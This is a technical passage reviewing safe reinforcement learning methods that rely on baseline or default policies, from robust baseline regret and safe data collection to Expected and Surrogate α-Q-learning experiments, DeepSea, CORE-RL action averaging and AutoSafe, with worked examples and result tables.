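A company or hospital that already has a working policy may want a guarantee that a learned replacement will do no worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, assume that the designer has an estimated model of the transitions and an error limit e(s,a) for each state and action. They then look for the policy π with the best worst-case improvement over the baseline π_B:

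max over π, min over models ξ, of ρ(π,ξ) − ρ(π_B,ξ)

where ρ(π,ξ) is the return of π if ξ is the true model, and ξ ranges over every model within the error limits. The baseline itself scores zero, so the solution is at least as good as the baseline in every one of these models.

Comparing both policies under the same model can reveal improvements that a common test misses. That test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. In one example, the optimal policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a state that the model describes exactly. Both policies then take the same action in a state where the outcome could be anything from −10 to 10. The common test rejects the optimal policy because its worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is 10. Under the same model, the optimal policy is better by 1 whatever the outcome.

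The best policy under this criterion may have to choose actions at random. Suppose that, compared with the baseline, action a1 gains 1 under one possible model and 0 under another, while a2 gains 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing each with probability ½ guarantees an expected gain of ½.

Theorem 5 of Petrik and colleagues bounds the loss relative to an optimal policy by the smaller of the baseline's own loss and

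[2γR_max/(1−γ)²] × (average e along the optimal policy + average e along the baseline)

These averages cover only the states that the two policies visit. For an agent that simply trusts the model, the bound depends on the largest error anywhere, and the agent is not guaranteed to match the baseline.

In practice the baseline's own loss will usually be the smaller figure. For example, in a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, under the paper's formula for e(s,a) at 95% confidence, the error part falls below the largest possible loss only after about six million samples of each action in each state. The theorem therefore mainly guarantees that the new policy is no worse than the old one.

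Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues simplify it by setting e(s,a) to zero wherever a is the baseline's action. The baseline's return is then the same in all the remaining models, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The solution is effectively a switching rule that keeps the baseline where other actions are too uncertain and departs from it where the model is accurate enough.

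The shortcut is reasonable if the baseline generated the data, because the data then cover its actions best. If the transitions for those actions are uncertain, the true model may lie outside the reduced set and the guarantee no longer holds. In a test on a small grid, the data came from a random policy instead of the baseline. Averaged over 40 runs, the shortcut still improved reliably on the baseline, and with few samples it did much better than the alternatives. Trusting the estimated model could give a policy much worse than the baseline.

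A baseline can also limit how an agent collects data. Websites often follow their production policy most of the time and choose actions uniformly at random otherwise. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, show that this mixture can waste information. In their example, the production policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The new policy must earn at least 80% as much as the production policy, whatever the rewards are, so each action must keep at least 80% of its original probability.

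| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production policy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Minimum for safety | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 55% production, 45% uniform | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.48 |
| Best safe policy | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

The variance of the least certain reward estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the smallest probability, so the best safe policy lowers it by about a fifth. To find this policy, Zhu and Kveton start from the minimum probabilities and distribute the remaining 0.2 among the rarest actions so that these end up equally likely. They prove that no safe policy has a higher smallest probability if the designer knows only the range of the rewards. The uniform mixture has a lower smallest probability because it uses part of its exploration on actions that the production policy already takes often.

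### A safe policy that runs for whole episodes

Constrained problems limit a separate cost, such as energy use or the number of collisions. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the agent knows a policy whose expected cost per episode, b, is below the limit c. In many applications, a "do-nothing" policy satisfies this condition. Without knowing such a policy, no algorithm can stay within the limit from the start and still learn well.

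Their algorithm also computes an optimistic policy, which would satisfy the limit if the unknown costs turned out to be favourable. Let w be a cautious upper estimate of that policy's cost. If w exceeds c, the agent follows the safe policy with probability

λ = (w−c)/(w−b)

which brings the expected cost λb + (1−λ)w down to exactly c. For example, if the limit is 10, the safe policy costs 8 and w is 18, then λ is 0.8. When more data lowers w to 12, λ drops to 0.5, and once w reaches 10 the agent no longer needs the safe policy. A safer default allows more exploration. If it costs 2 instead of 8, λ is only 0.5 even at w = 18.

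The agent draws a policy at random once per episode and follows it to the end, so a default that needs several steps to brake can finish braking. But the limit applies only to the expected cost. An episode in which the agent follows the optimistic policy may well exceed the limit, so the guarantee is poorly suited to preventing accidents that must never happen.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, show how quickly the agent can stop relying on the default. Let d = c − b be the safety margin. Rearranging the formula for λ gives

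λd = (1−λ)(w−c)

The right side is the excess of the estimated cost over the limit, multiplied by the probability that the optimistic policy runs. Running that policy produces the data that reduce the excess, so the right side adds up to only about √T over T episodes. The expected number of episodes under the safe policy is therefore at most of order √T/d. The regret, which is the total loss compared with the best policy within the limit, is of the same order. The earlier analysis by Stradi and colleagues gave √T/d² for margins below 1.

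Zuo and Stradi then improve the default itself. Their new algorithm begins by searching for a policy with a larger margin, stays within the limit while it does so, and uses the policy it finds as the new default. If ρ is the largest margin that any policy can achieve, the regret falls to about

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

They prove that no safe algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. With d = 0.1, ρ = 1 and a million episodes, the three results are 100,000, 10,000 and 1,010, ignoring constants. Replacing a barely safe default early therefore helps far more than tuning how often it acts.

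A mixture can also help prove a result about an algorithm that never runs it. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, treat problems with very many states, where the rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their algorithm follows the safe policy for a whole episode if it can't find another policy that meets the safety limit under cautious estimates. Otherwise it uses the learned policy alone. The proof uses a mixture of the safe and optimal policies to show that a good enough policy exists within the cautious limit. The bound on the number of episodes that need the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so going from a thousand episodes to a million roughly doubles it.

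### How the bounds compare

The Gaussian row of the table uses the corrected constants. δ is always the error in the value function that the method itself estimates, so the same δ may be harder to achieve with some methods than with others.

| Method | Bias | Effect of errors | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | αL/(1−γ) | 2(1−α)γδ/(1−γ) | One-step default loss |
| Gaussian noise | √(2/π)𝓛‖σ‖/(1−γ)² | γδ min(d,2)/(1−γ) | How fast rewards and transitions change with the action |
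| Lower discount factor | R_max(γ−γ′)/[(1−γ)(1−γ′)] | 2γ′εR_max/(1−γ′)³ | Largest reward and relative error ε |
| KL penalty | τK/(1−γ) | γ²δ²/[2τ(1−γ)] | Default's smallest probability for an optimal action |
| Adversary | αL_worst/(1−γ) | 2(1−α)γδ/(1−γ) | Loss from the worst single action |
| Previous policy | None permanent, but slow progress | Errors in the average gain ḡ | ḡ and the largest one-step gain or loss M |
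| Robust baseline regret | At most the baseline's own loss | Average model error × 2γR_max/(1−γ)² | Baseline and error limits for the model |
| Production policy with exploration | At most a chosen share of its reward | Variance proportional to 1/(smallest probability) | Production policy's probabilities |
| Safe policy for whole episodes | Total of order √T/d, or √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) with a better default | Included in the total | A safe policy and its margin d |

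## Experiments with a fixed mixing probability in mazes, Atari games and simulated robots

In 2019, Shani and colleagues ran experiments in a small maze, five Atari games and six simulated robot tasks. In each comparison, all the agents acted with the same amount of random interference, but only some allowed for it when they learned. The experiments therefore compare planning for a default with ignoring it. Since every agent had a default, they can't show directly whether having one limits the damage from errors.

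### The chosen action and the executed action

When a default policy may interfere, the agent chooses the action that looks best at each step, and then either that action or the default's is executed. Ordinary Q-learning uses only the executed action. Shani and colleagues record both the chosen and the executed action, which leads to two learning methods.

Expected α-Q-learning updates the estimate for the executed action and averages the default into the target. This is the older method of John and of Littman and colleagues, and its target is that of Expected Sarsa with a constant α. Surrogate α-Q-learning treats the default as part of the environment, so it credits the outcome to the chosen action. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the updates are

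Expected: q(s, executed) moves towards r + γ[(1−α) max q(s′,b) + α Σ π0(b|s′) q(s′,b)]

Surrogate: q_α(s, chosen) moves towards r + γ max q_α(s′,b)

The learning rate determines how far an estimate moves toward its target. At a rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way.

The Surrogate target has no explicit term for the default policy, but the default still affects it because r and s′ come from the action that was executed.

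Suppose that α = 0.3, γ = 0.99 and the default is uniformly random. In some square of the cliff maze the agent chooses to go right, but the default takes over and moves it up, with no reward. In the new square, the estimates of q are 0.80 for right, 0.76 for up, 0.76 for left and 0.40 for down. The best is 0.80 and the average is 0.68, so the Expected target is

0.99 × (0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.68) = 0.756

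| Method | Estimate that changes | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Up (executed) | 0.792 | 0.700 | 0.709 |
| Expected | Up (executed) | 0.756 | 0.700 | 0.706 |
| Surrogate | Right (chosen) | 0.756 | 0.720 | 0.724 |

The two new methods have the same target here because their estimates in the new square agree with each other. Lemma 9 of the 2019 paper relates the correct values in the same way as the proof of the error term did, with q now standing for the value of executing an action and q_α for the value of choosing it:

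q_α(s,a) = (1−α) q(s,a) + α Σ π0(b|s) q(s,b)

The second term does not depend on a, so both methods rank the actions identically and, once their estimates are correct, lead to the same α-optimal policy. But the differences between actions are smaller in the Surrogate version. In the new square, the value of right exceeds that of down by 0.40 under q but only by 0.28 under q_α.

The methods differ more visibly after an accident. Suppose the agent chooses to go right along the edge of the cliff, but the default policy steps off instead, for a reward of −1. The Expected method lowers its estimate for stepping down. The Surrogate method lowers its estimate for going right, from 0.72 to 0.55, although going right did not cause the fall. In the long run this is correct, because the default policy would cause just as many falls whatever the agent chose. But after a single fall the other actions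 still have their old estimates, so one of them may now look better than going right.

The full Surrogate algorithm avoids this problem by updating the value of every action at every step. When the default acts, the values of all actions in that state move towards the same target, since the agent's choice made no difference. When the default does not act, the chosen action gets the usual update, and the values of the others move towards those in a second table, which the algorithm learns by the Expected method. On average, these updates reproduce Lemma 9.

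Shani and colleagues proved that both algorithms converge to the correct values if the learning rates shrink suitably and every action is executed infinitely often in every state. A uniformly random default satisfies the second condition in any state the agent keeps visiting, but an engineered default that always picks the same action in a given state would not. Shani and colleagues could not prove convergence for the simple Surrogate rule on its own, because an agent that keeps choosing one action never updates the values of the others.

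The deep-learning experiments nevertheless used the simple rule. Deep Q-learning stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains a neural network on random samples from it. The Surrogate version differs only in storing the chosen action instead of the executed one.

### The T-shaped cliff maze

This is the cliff maze described earlier, with two additions. A barrier divides it, leaving only a narrow passage between its two halves, and three squares above the cliff, near the start, give a reward of 0.0001 per visit. Collecting that reward forever would be worth at most 0.01, but the reward gives an agent that avoids crossing some incentive to stay.

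Shani and colleagues first tried α = 0.1, which performed badly. An agent that has never seen the goal needs random steps to get through the passage, so they raised α to 0.3. They ran each algorithm 2,000 times.

With α = 0.3 everywhere, the two new methods improved faster than Q-learning because they learned sooner which squares to avoid. Their policies also scored higher once the default was switched off, which is consistent with Proposition 3. However, at α = 0.3 the α-optimal policy is to stay in the left half of the maze, so the agent does not reach the goal even with the default switched off.

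In the second version of the experiment, Shani and colleagues used the prior knowledge that L(s) is high near the barrier. They lowered α to 0.1 in the passage and the two squares around it, and kept it at 0.3 elsewhere. On a square with the cliff on one side, this reduces the risk of a random step over the edge from 7.5% to 2.5%. If all three squares border the cliff, the risk of falling while crossing them drops from about 21% to about 7%. The new methods did better because crossing was less dangerous and their estimates reflected the lower risk.

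Q-learning did not benefit from lowering α(s). Its target does not contain α, so its target values are the same whether the default policy acts 30% or 10% of the time. Lowering α(s) corrects excessive caution, which Q-learning did not have.

The maze also shows a problem with using one α for two purposes. The agent needed a lot of randomness to find the goal, but the same randomness made the goal not worth going to. The designers could separate these two effects only because they knew where the danger was.

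### Five Atari games

The Atari experiments started from Double DQN, a 2016 version of deep Q-learning that reduces overestimation by using one copy of the network to pick the best next action and another to evaluate it. Shani and colleagues changed only the update rules and did not tune any other settings. The default policy chose actions uniformly at random, and the mixing probability α was 0.01 in training and 0.001 in testing. In a game with 2,000 decisions, the default policy would choose the action about 20 times in training and twice in testing.

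The chosen Atari games resemble the cliff maze in that one wrong action can suddenly end the episode. In Qbert, for example, the player can jump off the edge of a pyramid. The table gives the test scores with 90% confidence intervals, but the paper does not give the number of training runs behind them.

| Game | Double DQN | Expected | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 402 ± 14 | 390 ± 5 | 392 ± 5 |
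| Fishing Derby | −37 ± 15 | −19 ± 34 | −3 ± 19 |
| Frostbite | 1,720 ± 191 | 1,638 ± 292 | 2,686 ± 278 |
| Qbert | 15,627 ± 497 | 15,780 ± 206 | 16,082 ± 338 |
| Riverraid | 9,049 ± 443 | 9,491 ± 802 | 12,846 ± 241 |

The Surrogate method clearly outscored Double DQN in two games, by 42% in Riverraid and 56% in Frostbite. The two methods' intervals just touch in Fishing Derby and overlap in Qbert, and the Surrogate method scored slightly lower in Breakout. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that planning for random actions can hurt performance in games that demand great precision.

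The Expected method never beat Double DQN by more than the uncertainty. In Frostbite its training score was clearly worse, at 794 ± 158 compared with 1,191 ± 171. The method's small effect is unsurprising, because at α = 0.01 its target hardly differs from the ordinary one. If an average action is worth 10% less than the best action, the target falls by 0.1%.

The Surrogate method's gains are much harder to explain. By Lemma 9, it has the same target policy as the Expected method, and at α = 0.01 it changes the stored action on at most 1% of steps. Yet it scored over 3,000 points more than the Expected method in Riverraid, so the difference must come from how it learns that policy.

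### Six simulated robot tasks

The robot tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and involve balancing a pole or making a simulated body run or hop. The agents explore with Gaussian noise instead of a fixed default policy, so the Gaussian theorem applies in place of Theorem 4.

The agents were based on DDPG, a 2015 algorithm in which an actor network outputs an action and a critic network estimates its value. The Expected version trains both networks on averages over several random draws of the noise. The Surrogate version again just stores the action as it was before the noise was added. All agents trained with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.2, and the results are averages over ten random seeds. The paper doesn't explain how the uncertainties for these tasks were calculated.

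| Task | DDPG, with noise | Surrogate, with noise | DDPG, no noise | Expected, no noise | Surrogate, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 809 ± 47 | 993 ± 110 | 1,611 ± 120 | 1,924 ± 126 | 1,754 ± 184 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,255 ± 804 | 3,848 ± 248 | 2,729 ± 936 | 3,147 ± 986 | 4,579 ± 298 |
| Hopper | 1,864 ± 139 | 2,566 ± 155 | 3,099 ± 113 | 3,071 ± 50 | 3,037 ± 78 |
| Humanoid | 1,281 ± 142 | 1,703 ± 272 | 1,688 ± 223 | 1,994 ± 389 | 2,154 ± 408 |
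| Inverted pendulum | 694 ± 109 | 998 ± 3 | 999 ± 2 | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| Walker | 1,722 ± 170 | 2,587 ± 214 | 3,031 ± 298 | 3,315 ± 147 | 3,501 ± 240 |

With the noise on, the Surrogate method beat DDPG in all six tasks by more than the stated uncertainties. Shani and colleagues call this "no surprise" in their summary of the work, since the method optimises performance under exactly that noise. They give more weight to the tests without noise, but the evidence there is weaker. In those tests, the Surrogate method's range lies wholly above DDPG's only in HalfCheetah, and the Expected method's only in Ant.

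The results for Hopper and the inverted pendulum are the most informative. With noise, the Surrogate method balanced the pole much better than DDPG, but without noise both balanced it almost perfectly. In Hopper, the Surrogate method did much better than DDPG with noise and slightly worse without it. Ordinary DDPG had evidently learned a good policy for each task, but one that, like the path along the edge of the cliff, coped badly with random disturbances. The Surrogate method learned a policy that could tolerate the noise because it planned for it.

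HalfCheetah is different because the Surrogate method kept its lead even without the noise. Its score also varied much less, with an uncertainty of 298 compared with 936 for DDPG. Some of DDPG's runs may have gone badly, in which case the Surrogate method's gain came from more reliable training.

### Possible explanations for the gains

These results do not test the trade-off in Theorem 4. Shani and colleagues did not measure the value error δ or the one-step default loss L in the Atari games or robot tasks. They used a single α for all the games and a single σ for all the robots, so there is no curve to compare with the theory. A test would need several values of α, including zero, for the same learned policy.

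The effects, such as a 42% higher score in Riverraid, are also too large for the factor 1−α to explain. At α = 0.01, this factor lowers the error term by only 1%, and it does so for every agent, because ordinary Double DQN also mixes in the same default policy when it acts. Under the theorem, a smaller δ for the Surrogate method could explain the difference indirectly, but nobody has checked whether its δ was smaller.

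Better training data is at least as plausible an explanation. An agent that falls off a cliff early in an episode learns nothing about what lies beyond it. An agent that allows for random steps keeps its distance from the edge, so its episodes last longer and it sees more of the game. Shani and colleagues give this explanation in both the paper and the summary. It is a good reason to plan for exploration while exploring, but no reason to keep a default policy after training.

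They suggest that the Surrogate method did better than the Expected one because it is easier to implement and, in the robot tasks, avoids having to sample the noise. The second reason is reasonable for the robot tasks, but it can't explain the Atari results, because there the Expected method can average exactly over a short list of actions. Storing chosen actions may also matter, because an action that the network never prefers then never appears in the buffer, whereas in ordinary Double DQN the random steps supply examples of it. This changes which estimates the network learns to get right, but it isn't clear that this should help.

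The scores suggest that the random default did more harm than good as a fallback in these tasks. Every method, including ordinary Double DQN and DDPG, scored higher in testing than in training in every game and robot task. If random actions had been helping the agents recover from serious errors, reducing them in testing should sometimes have lowered the score. This is only a rough comparison, because training scores come from agents that are still learning.

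### Later tests of the same ideas

No independent group appears to have repeated the Atari and robot experiments. Shani's code is public under the name *ExplorationConsciousRL*, but it relies on an old version of the OpenAI Baselines library and was tested with TensorFlow 1.6.

The closest later test, in *ES-C51* (Tandon, Vamplew and Foale, 2025), concerns the Expected method. It used C51, an algorithm that estimates the whole probability distribution of the return instead of just its average, to compare a greedy target with one that averages over the agent's exploratory actions. Both agents explored in the same way, favouring actions with higher estimated values and becoming almost greedy as training went on, so there was no fixed default and no constant α.

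The averaging target had the higher mean score in 16 of 22 environments, with ten seeds each. By the paper's significance tests, it was better in eight, worse in three and not clearly different in the other eleven. The environments included three of the 2019 games, each in a deterministic and a randomised version. In Riverraid the averaging target scored 18% and 9% higher, both significant differences. In Frostbite and Qbert it did better in one version and worse in the other, but not significantly.

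This supports the general idea of including exploration in the target, at least for some games. But the agents still scored only around 2,000 in Riverraid and around 100 in Frostbite, compared with 9,049 and 1,720 for ordinary Double DQN in 2019. Tandon and colleagues also report that performance depended on how quickly exploration decreased, and that in some randomised games the averaging target lost its early lead as the agent became greedy.

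Research on agents whose unsafe actions are blocked provides separate evidence on whether to credit the chosen or the executed action. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated quadrotor under a safety check that replaced any action it could not verify as safe. They averaged the results over five algorithms with ten seeds each. Learning from the executed action gave lower rewards than learning from the chosen one, which fits the 2019 results. Crediting the chosen action and adding a penalty whenever the check replaced it worked best. When the check instead moved an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, learning from the executed action did help, so the finding depends on the kind of override.

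Unlike random mixing, a safety check reacts to what the agent chooses. Lemma 9 and the guarantee that removing the default never hurts both require that the default in the surrogate decision process does not depend on that choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how a safety check, or shield, can make choosing an unsafe action part of the agent's optimal policy. This can happen if the agent credits the unsafe choice with the reward of the safe action that replaced it. The resulting policy is harmless while the shield stays in place, but the designer can no longer safely remove the shield after training.

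### Where uniform random defaults fail: DeepSea

In the T-shaped maze, the agent had to get through one narrow passage. The DeepSea test problem makes this kind of requirement as severe as possible. The agent has two actions in each state and gets a reward only if it makes H correct choices in a row.

An agent that acts completely at random succeeds with probability 2^−H per episode. For H = 10, that is one in 1,024, so the agent has a 62% chance of finding the reward at least once in 1,000 episodes. For H = 20, that chance is about 0.1%. Mixing can make success even less likely. If the learned policy prefers the wrong action everywhere, the default has to supply every correct action, which happens with probability (α/2)^H per episode. With α = 0.3 and H = 10, that is about one in 170 million.

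In *Delightful Exploration*, Osband (2026) ran this test with H from 2 to 50, using 1,000 episodes and 30 seeds for each size. The ε-greedy agent, which started with a high rate of random actions and gradually lowered it, did rapidly worse as H grew. Two other methods did much better. One was posterior sampling, which draws a complete model of the problem from the agent's current beliefs and follows the best policy for that model for a whole episode. This lets it try a long, consistent sequence of actions, whereas a random default draws a new action at every step.

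The other is Osband's own method, which keeps the structure of a mixture but intervenes selectively. It takes how much better an action might turn out to be than the current policy, and multiplies this by a measure of how unlikely the policy is to choose that action. If the product exceeds a fixed threshold for some action, the method may override the policy with that action. Otherwise the current policy acts. In DeepSea, the method did at least as well as posterior sampling at every size tested.

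Osband did not test the Expected and Surrogate methods, but neither would solve the ε-greedy agent's problem, because they change how the agent learns from a reward, not how it finds one. If all estimates start at zero, both update rules leave them at zero until the agent first reaches the reward.

Mixing in a random default at a constant rate keeps reducing reward even after the agent has learned the best policy. The default picks the wrong action half the time, and one wrong action forfeits the reward. With H = 50, an agent with a perfect policy succeeds in only 0.95^50, or about 8%, of episodes when α = 0.1, and in 78% when α = 0.01. More generally, Osband proves that if random overrides continue at a constant rate after the agent has found the best action, total loss grows in proportion to running time.

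Selective overrides avoid much of this loss, but they lack the independence from the agent's estimates that makes a default useful against errors. If the agent wrongly estimates that an action has no potential, the override will not try it either. Osband notes that exploration can shut off too early when the agent's initial assumptions are unfavourable, and the method has no worst-case guarantee. An engineered controller, by contrast, can carry out a long sequence of sensible actions without relying on the learned estimates.

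## Experiments that average the learned action with an engineered controller's

With action averaging, the default is often an engineered controller that worked before any learning started. At each step the agent executes

(1−w) × learned action + w × controller's action

where w is the controller's weight. If one steers left and the other right, the result can be straight ahead, an action that neither proposed and that random mixing would never produce.

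Whether averaging helps depends on how the loss grows with the distance from the best action. Suppose that, for a single decision, it grows with the square of that distance. The controller is always off by b, and the learned action has random errors with mean zero and variance σ². The expected loss is then proportional to

wb² + (1−w)σ² under random mixing

w²b² + (1−w)²σ² under averaging

Under random mixing, the loss is linear in w, like the bound of Theorem 4 for a fixed value error, so the best weight is 0 or 1. Under averaging, the best weight is between 0 and 1 and satisfies w/(1−w) = σ²/b². If the learned action's typical error is twice the controller's, that weight is 0.8 and the loss is 0.8b². The loss would be b² with the controller alone, 4b² with the learned action alone, and 1.6b² with random mixing at the same weight. If there is an obstacle straight ahead, the result reverses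 because the loss is greatest in the middle.

### CORE-RL and its theorem

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, named their version of action averaging CORE-RL. They set the controller's weight through a parameter λ:

w = λ/(1+λ)

With λ = 1 the two actions have equal weight, and with λ = 4 the controller's gets 80% of the weight. The averaged action minimises the squared distance to the learned action plus λ times the squared distance to the controller's action. CORE-RL therefore resembles a KL penalty, but it changes the executed action directly.

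The CORE-RL theorem bounds both the bias of the resulting policy and its variance between training runs. CORE-RL learns by policy gradient. It estimates from sampled episodes how the return would change with each policy parameter, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. These estimates are noisy, so runs that differ only in their random seeds can end with very different policies. Averaging multiplies the learned action by 1/(1+λ) and therefore its variance by (1/(1+λ))², which is 4% at λ = 4. This calculation covers a single update and assumes that the gradient estimate is as noisy as it would be without the controller.

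In the theorem, bias is the total variation distance between the executed policy and the optimal one. With finitely many actions, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. The distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. According to the theorem, once learning has converged, the bias is at most λ/(1+λ) times the controller's distance from the optimal policy.

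Two deterministic policies refute this. Suppose the optimal action is 1, which the agent has learned, and the controller always chooses 0. These policies are at distance 1, so with λ = 1 the bias should be at most 0.5. But the agent always executes the average, 0.5, and never 1, so the bias is 1. Under random mixing it would execute each action half the time, and the bias would be exactly 0.5. The proof is wrong because it averages the two policies' action probabilities, while the algorithm averages their actions.

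The theorem's lower limit on the bias fails for the same reason. If the agent proposes 2 in this example, the average is 1 and the bias is zero, but the formula gives a minimum of 0.5.

Distances between actions do scale linearly with the controller's weight w. If the learned action is optimal, the executed action is w times as far from it as the controller's action is. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) uses this distance in its version of the lower limit.

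*Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reuses the 2019 bound and its proof for defaults that come from large pretrained models. In its robot experiments, GPT-4V, a language model that also processes images, wrote the default policy as a short program, and a penalty pulled the learned policy towards it. After at most an hour of training per task, a real robot arm succeeded in 86% of trials across five tasks. The default alone succeeded in 22% and ordinary reinforcement learning in none. These results don't depend on the theorem, and they don't isolate the effect of the default policy, because pretrained models also supplied the rewards.

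Cheng and colleagues note that their theorem concerns the policy, not the reward. The same is true of the corrected version, because how much a given deviation affects the reward depends on the state.

Tian and colleagues do bound the return, though relative to the controller's instead of the optimum. If Δa is the largest gap between the learned action and the controller's, the two returns differ by at most

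𝓛(1−w)Δa/(1−γ)²

with 𝓛 as in the theorem on Gaussian noise. (Their formula also contains the number of states, but the proof works without it.) A heavy weight on a good controller thus preserves most of its return. However, 𝓛 is finite only if the transition probabilities change gradually with the action. In an environment without randomness, even a slightly different action can lead with certainty to a different next state, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

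### Raising the weight when the value estimate predicts badly

CORE-RL can also adjust λ at every step, using the temporal-difference (TD) error. This is the gap between the estimated value of an action and what the agent finds one step later:

TD error = r + γq(s′,a′) − q(s,a)

λ = λ_max × (1 − exp(−C × |TD error|))

The designer chooses λ_max and C. With λ_max = 10 and C = 1, a TD error of 0.1 gives the controller 49% of the weight and an error of 1 gives it 86%. The rule uses the error from the previous step because the current error also depends on the next state.

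In the quadratic example the best λ is σ²/b², so it makes sense to raise λ when the learned action is less reliable. But a small TD error only means that successive estimates are consistent. By the earlier bound on δ, the value error at γ = 0.99 can still be up to 100 times the largest gap between them. An untrained network that predicts roughly zero everywhere has small TD errors wherever rewards are small, so the learned action gets most of the weight there. Random rewards cause large TD errors even when the estimates are exact, so the learned action gets less weight.

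### Balancing a pole, following cars and racing

Cheng and colleagues tested CORE-RL on three tasks. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. In car-following, it controls the fourth car in a chain of five and tries to save fuel without hitting its neighbours, whose movements come from recordings made on an 8-mile stretch of public road. In TORCS, a racing simulator, the agent receives 29 sensor readings and controls steering, acceleration and brakes.

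| Task | Engineered controller | Runs per setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Linear controller from a model with errors of about 60% in mass and length | 6 | λ ≈ 4 (80% controller) |
| Car-following | Accelerates or brakes at fixed rates to keep its distance | 6 | λ ≈ 5 (83% controller) |
| Racing | Simple feedback rules for steering, acceleration and brakes | 5 | λ adjusted by TD error |

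In cart-pole and car-following, intermediate values of λ gave higher rewards than either the controller or DDPG alone. With a small λ, performance was poor and varied widely between runs. Raising λ beyond the best value reduced the variance further but also lowered the reward. In racing, the adjustable λ gave faster laps than the controller or DDPG. Two other learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, never completed a lap on their own.

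The results fit the quadratic calculation, in which λ = 4 is best when the learned action's typical error is twice the controller's. But nobody measured those errors, and the controller also affected which data the agent collected. On the cart-pole, Cheng and colleagues tried penalising the agent for departing from the controller, or training it beforehand to copy the controller, instead of averaging the actions. Both alternatives led to lower rewards and high variance, which suggests that averaging the actions during learning matters.

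They also proved that if the controller is robust enough and the learned action stays within a fixed distance of the controller's, the system remains in a region around its target state. The guaranteed radius has one part due to errors in the model and another proportional to 1/(1+λ). Raising λ from 1 to 4 shrinks the second part by 60% and leaves the first unchanged. In the simulated cart-pole, the largest deviations also shrank as λ rose.

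### Learning from the proposed or the executed action

CORE-RL updates its policy as if the agent had chosen the averaged action itself. Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, show how this can fail on a cart-pole whose controller always pushes left. When the pole is upright and still, the best executed force is zero, so an agent that learns from executed actions proposes zero. Averaging zero with the controller's action leaves half of the controller's push, and the pole falls. An agent that learns from its own proposals finds that it must push right to cancel the controller's push.

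A similar question about chosen and executed actions arose in the 2019 experiments by Shani and colleagues, but both methods there led to the same policy because both accounted for the default, whereas here only one does. Compensating for the controller also makes the agent depend on it. Without the controller's push to the left, the agent's push to the right would topple the pole. Averaging therefore has no counterpart to Proposition 3's guarantee about removing the default.

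Cramer and colleagues therefore give the agent the current weight as an extra input, so it can learn how much to compensate for each weight. To set the weight, they train several value networks on different random parts of the data and give the controller more weight where the networks disagree strongly.

Cramer and colleagues compared their method with CORE-RL in simulated car racing, with ten training runs each. The two methods learned about equally fast and reached similar returns, but theirs left the track considerably less often. A faster-learning version, with 20 network updates per step, left it fewer than 20 times on average during training. They then tested the ten trained agents on ten unseen tracks. The basic version finished 97% of the drives and the faster-learning version 95%. The controller alone finished all of them, but more slowly.

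In the eight failures, the networks did disagree and the controller took over, but it could not rescue the car. A controller that never fails when it drives alone may still fail in situations that only a faster policy gets into.

### AutoSafe: a weight that rises with risk

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, by Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), ties the weight to physical risk instead of the quality of the value estimate. Their method, AutoSafe, executes

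(1−λ(s)) × learned action + λ(s) × safe action

Here λ(s) is the controller's weight itself, between 0 and 1. As the system approaches a safety limit, λ(s) rises and the average executed action moves towards the controller's safe action. If the learned action includes Gaussian exploration noise, mixing multiplies the noise's variance by (1−λ)². At λ = 0.9, 1% of the variance remains, so random exploration is unlikely to push the system over the limit.

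Cao and colleagues also derive the smallest weight that is sufficient for a chosen level of risk. Define a safety margin that is positive when an action is safe. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the margin under the learned policy, and let m be the margin of the safe action. If the margin changes linearly between the two actions, the executed action has a mean margin of (1−λ)μ + λm and a standard deviation of (1−λ)σ. The designer requires the mean to be at least z standard deviations above zero. For a normal distribution, z = 2.33 corresponds to a 1% risk. Solving for λ gives

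λ* = (zσ − μ)/(m − μ + zσ)

or zero if the learned policy already meets the requirement. With μ = σ = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the safe action needs a weight of about 21%.

The linearity assumption excludes cases like the obstacle, where the average of two safe proposals is unsafe. The 1% risk limit also applies to each step, so an agent that stays at the limit for 500 steps would average about five violations.

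AutoSafe does not use this formula while running, because σ is hard to estimate reliably. It computes a margin d(s), scaled from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its boundary, and sets

λ(s) = [exp(p(1−d(s))) − 1]/[exp(p) − 1]

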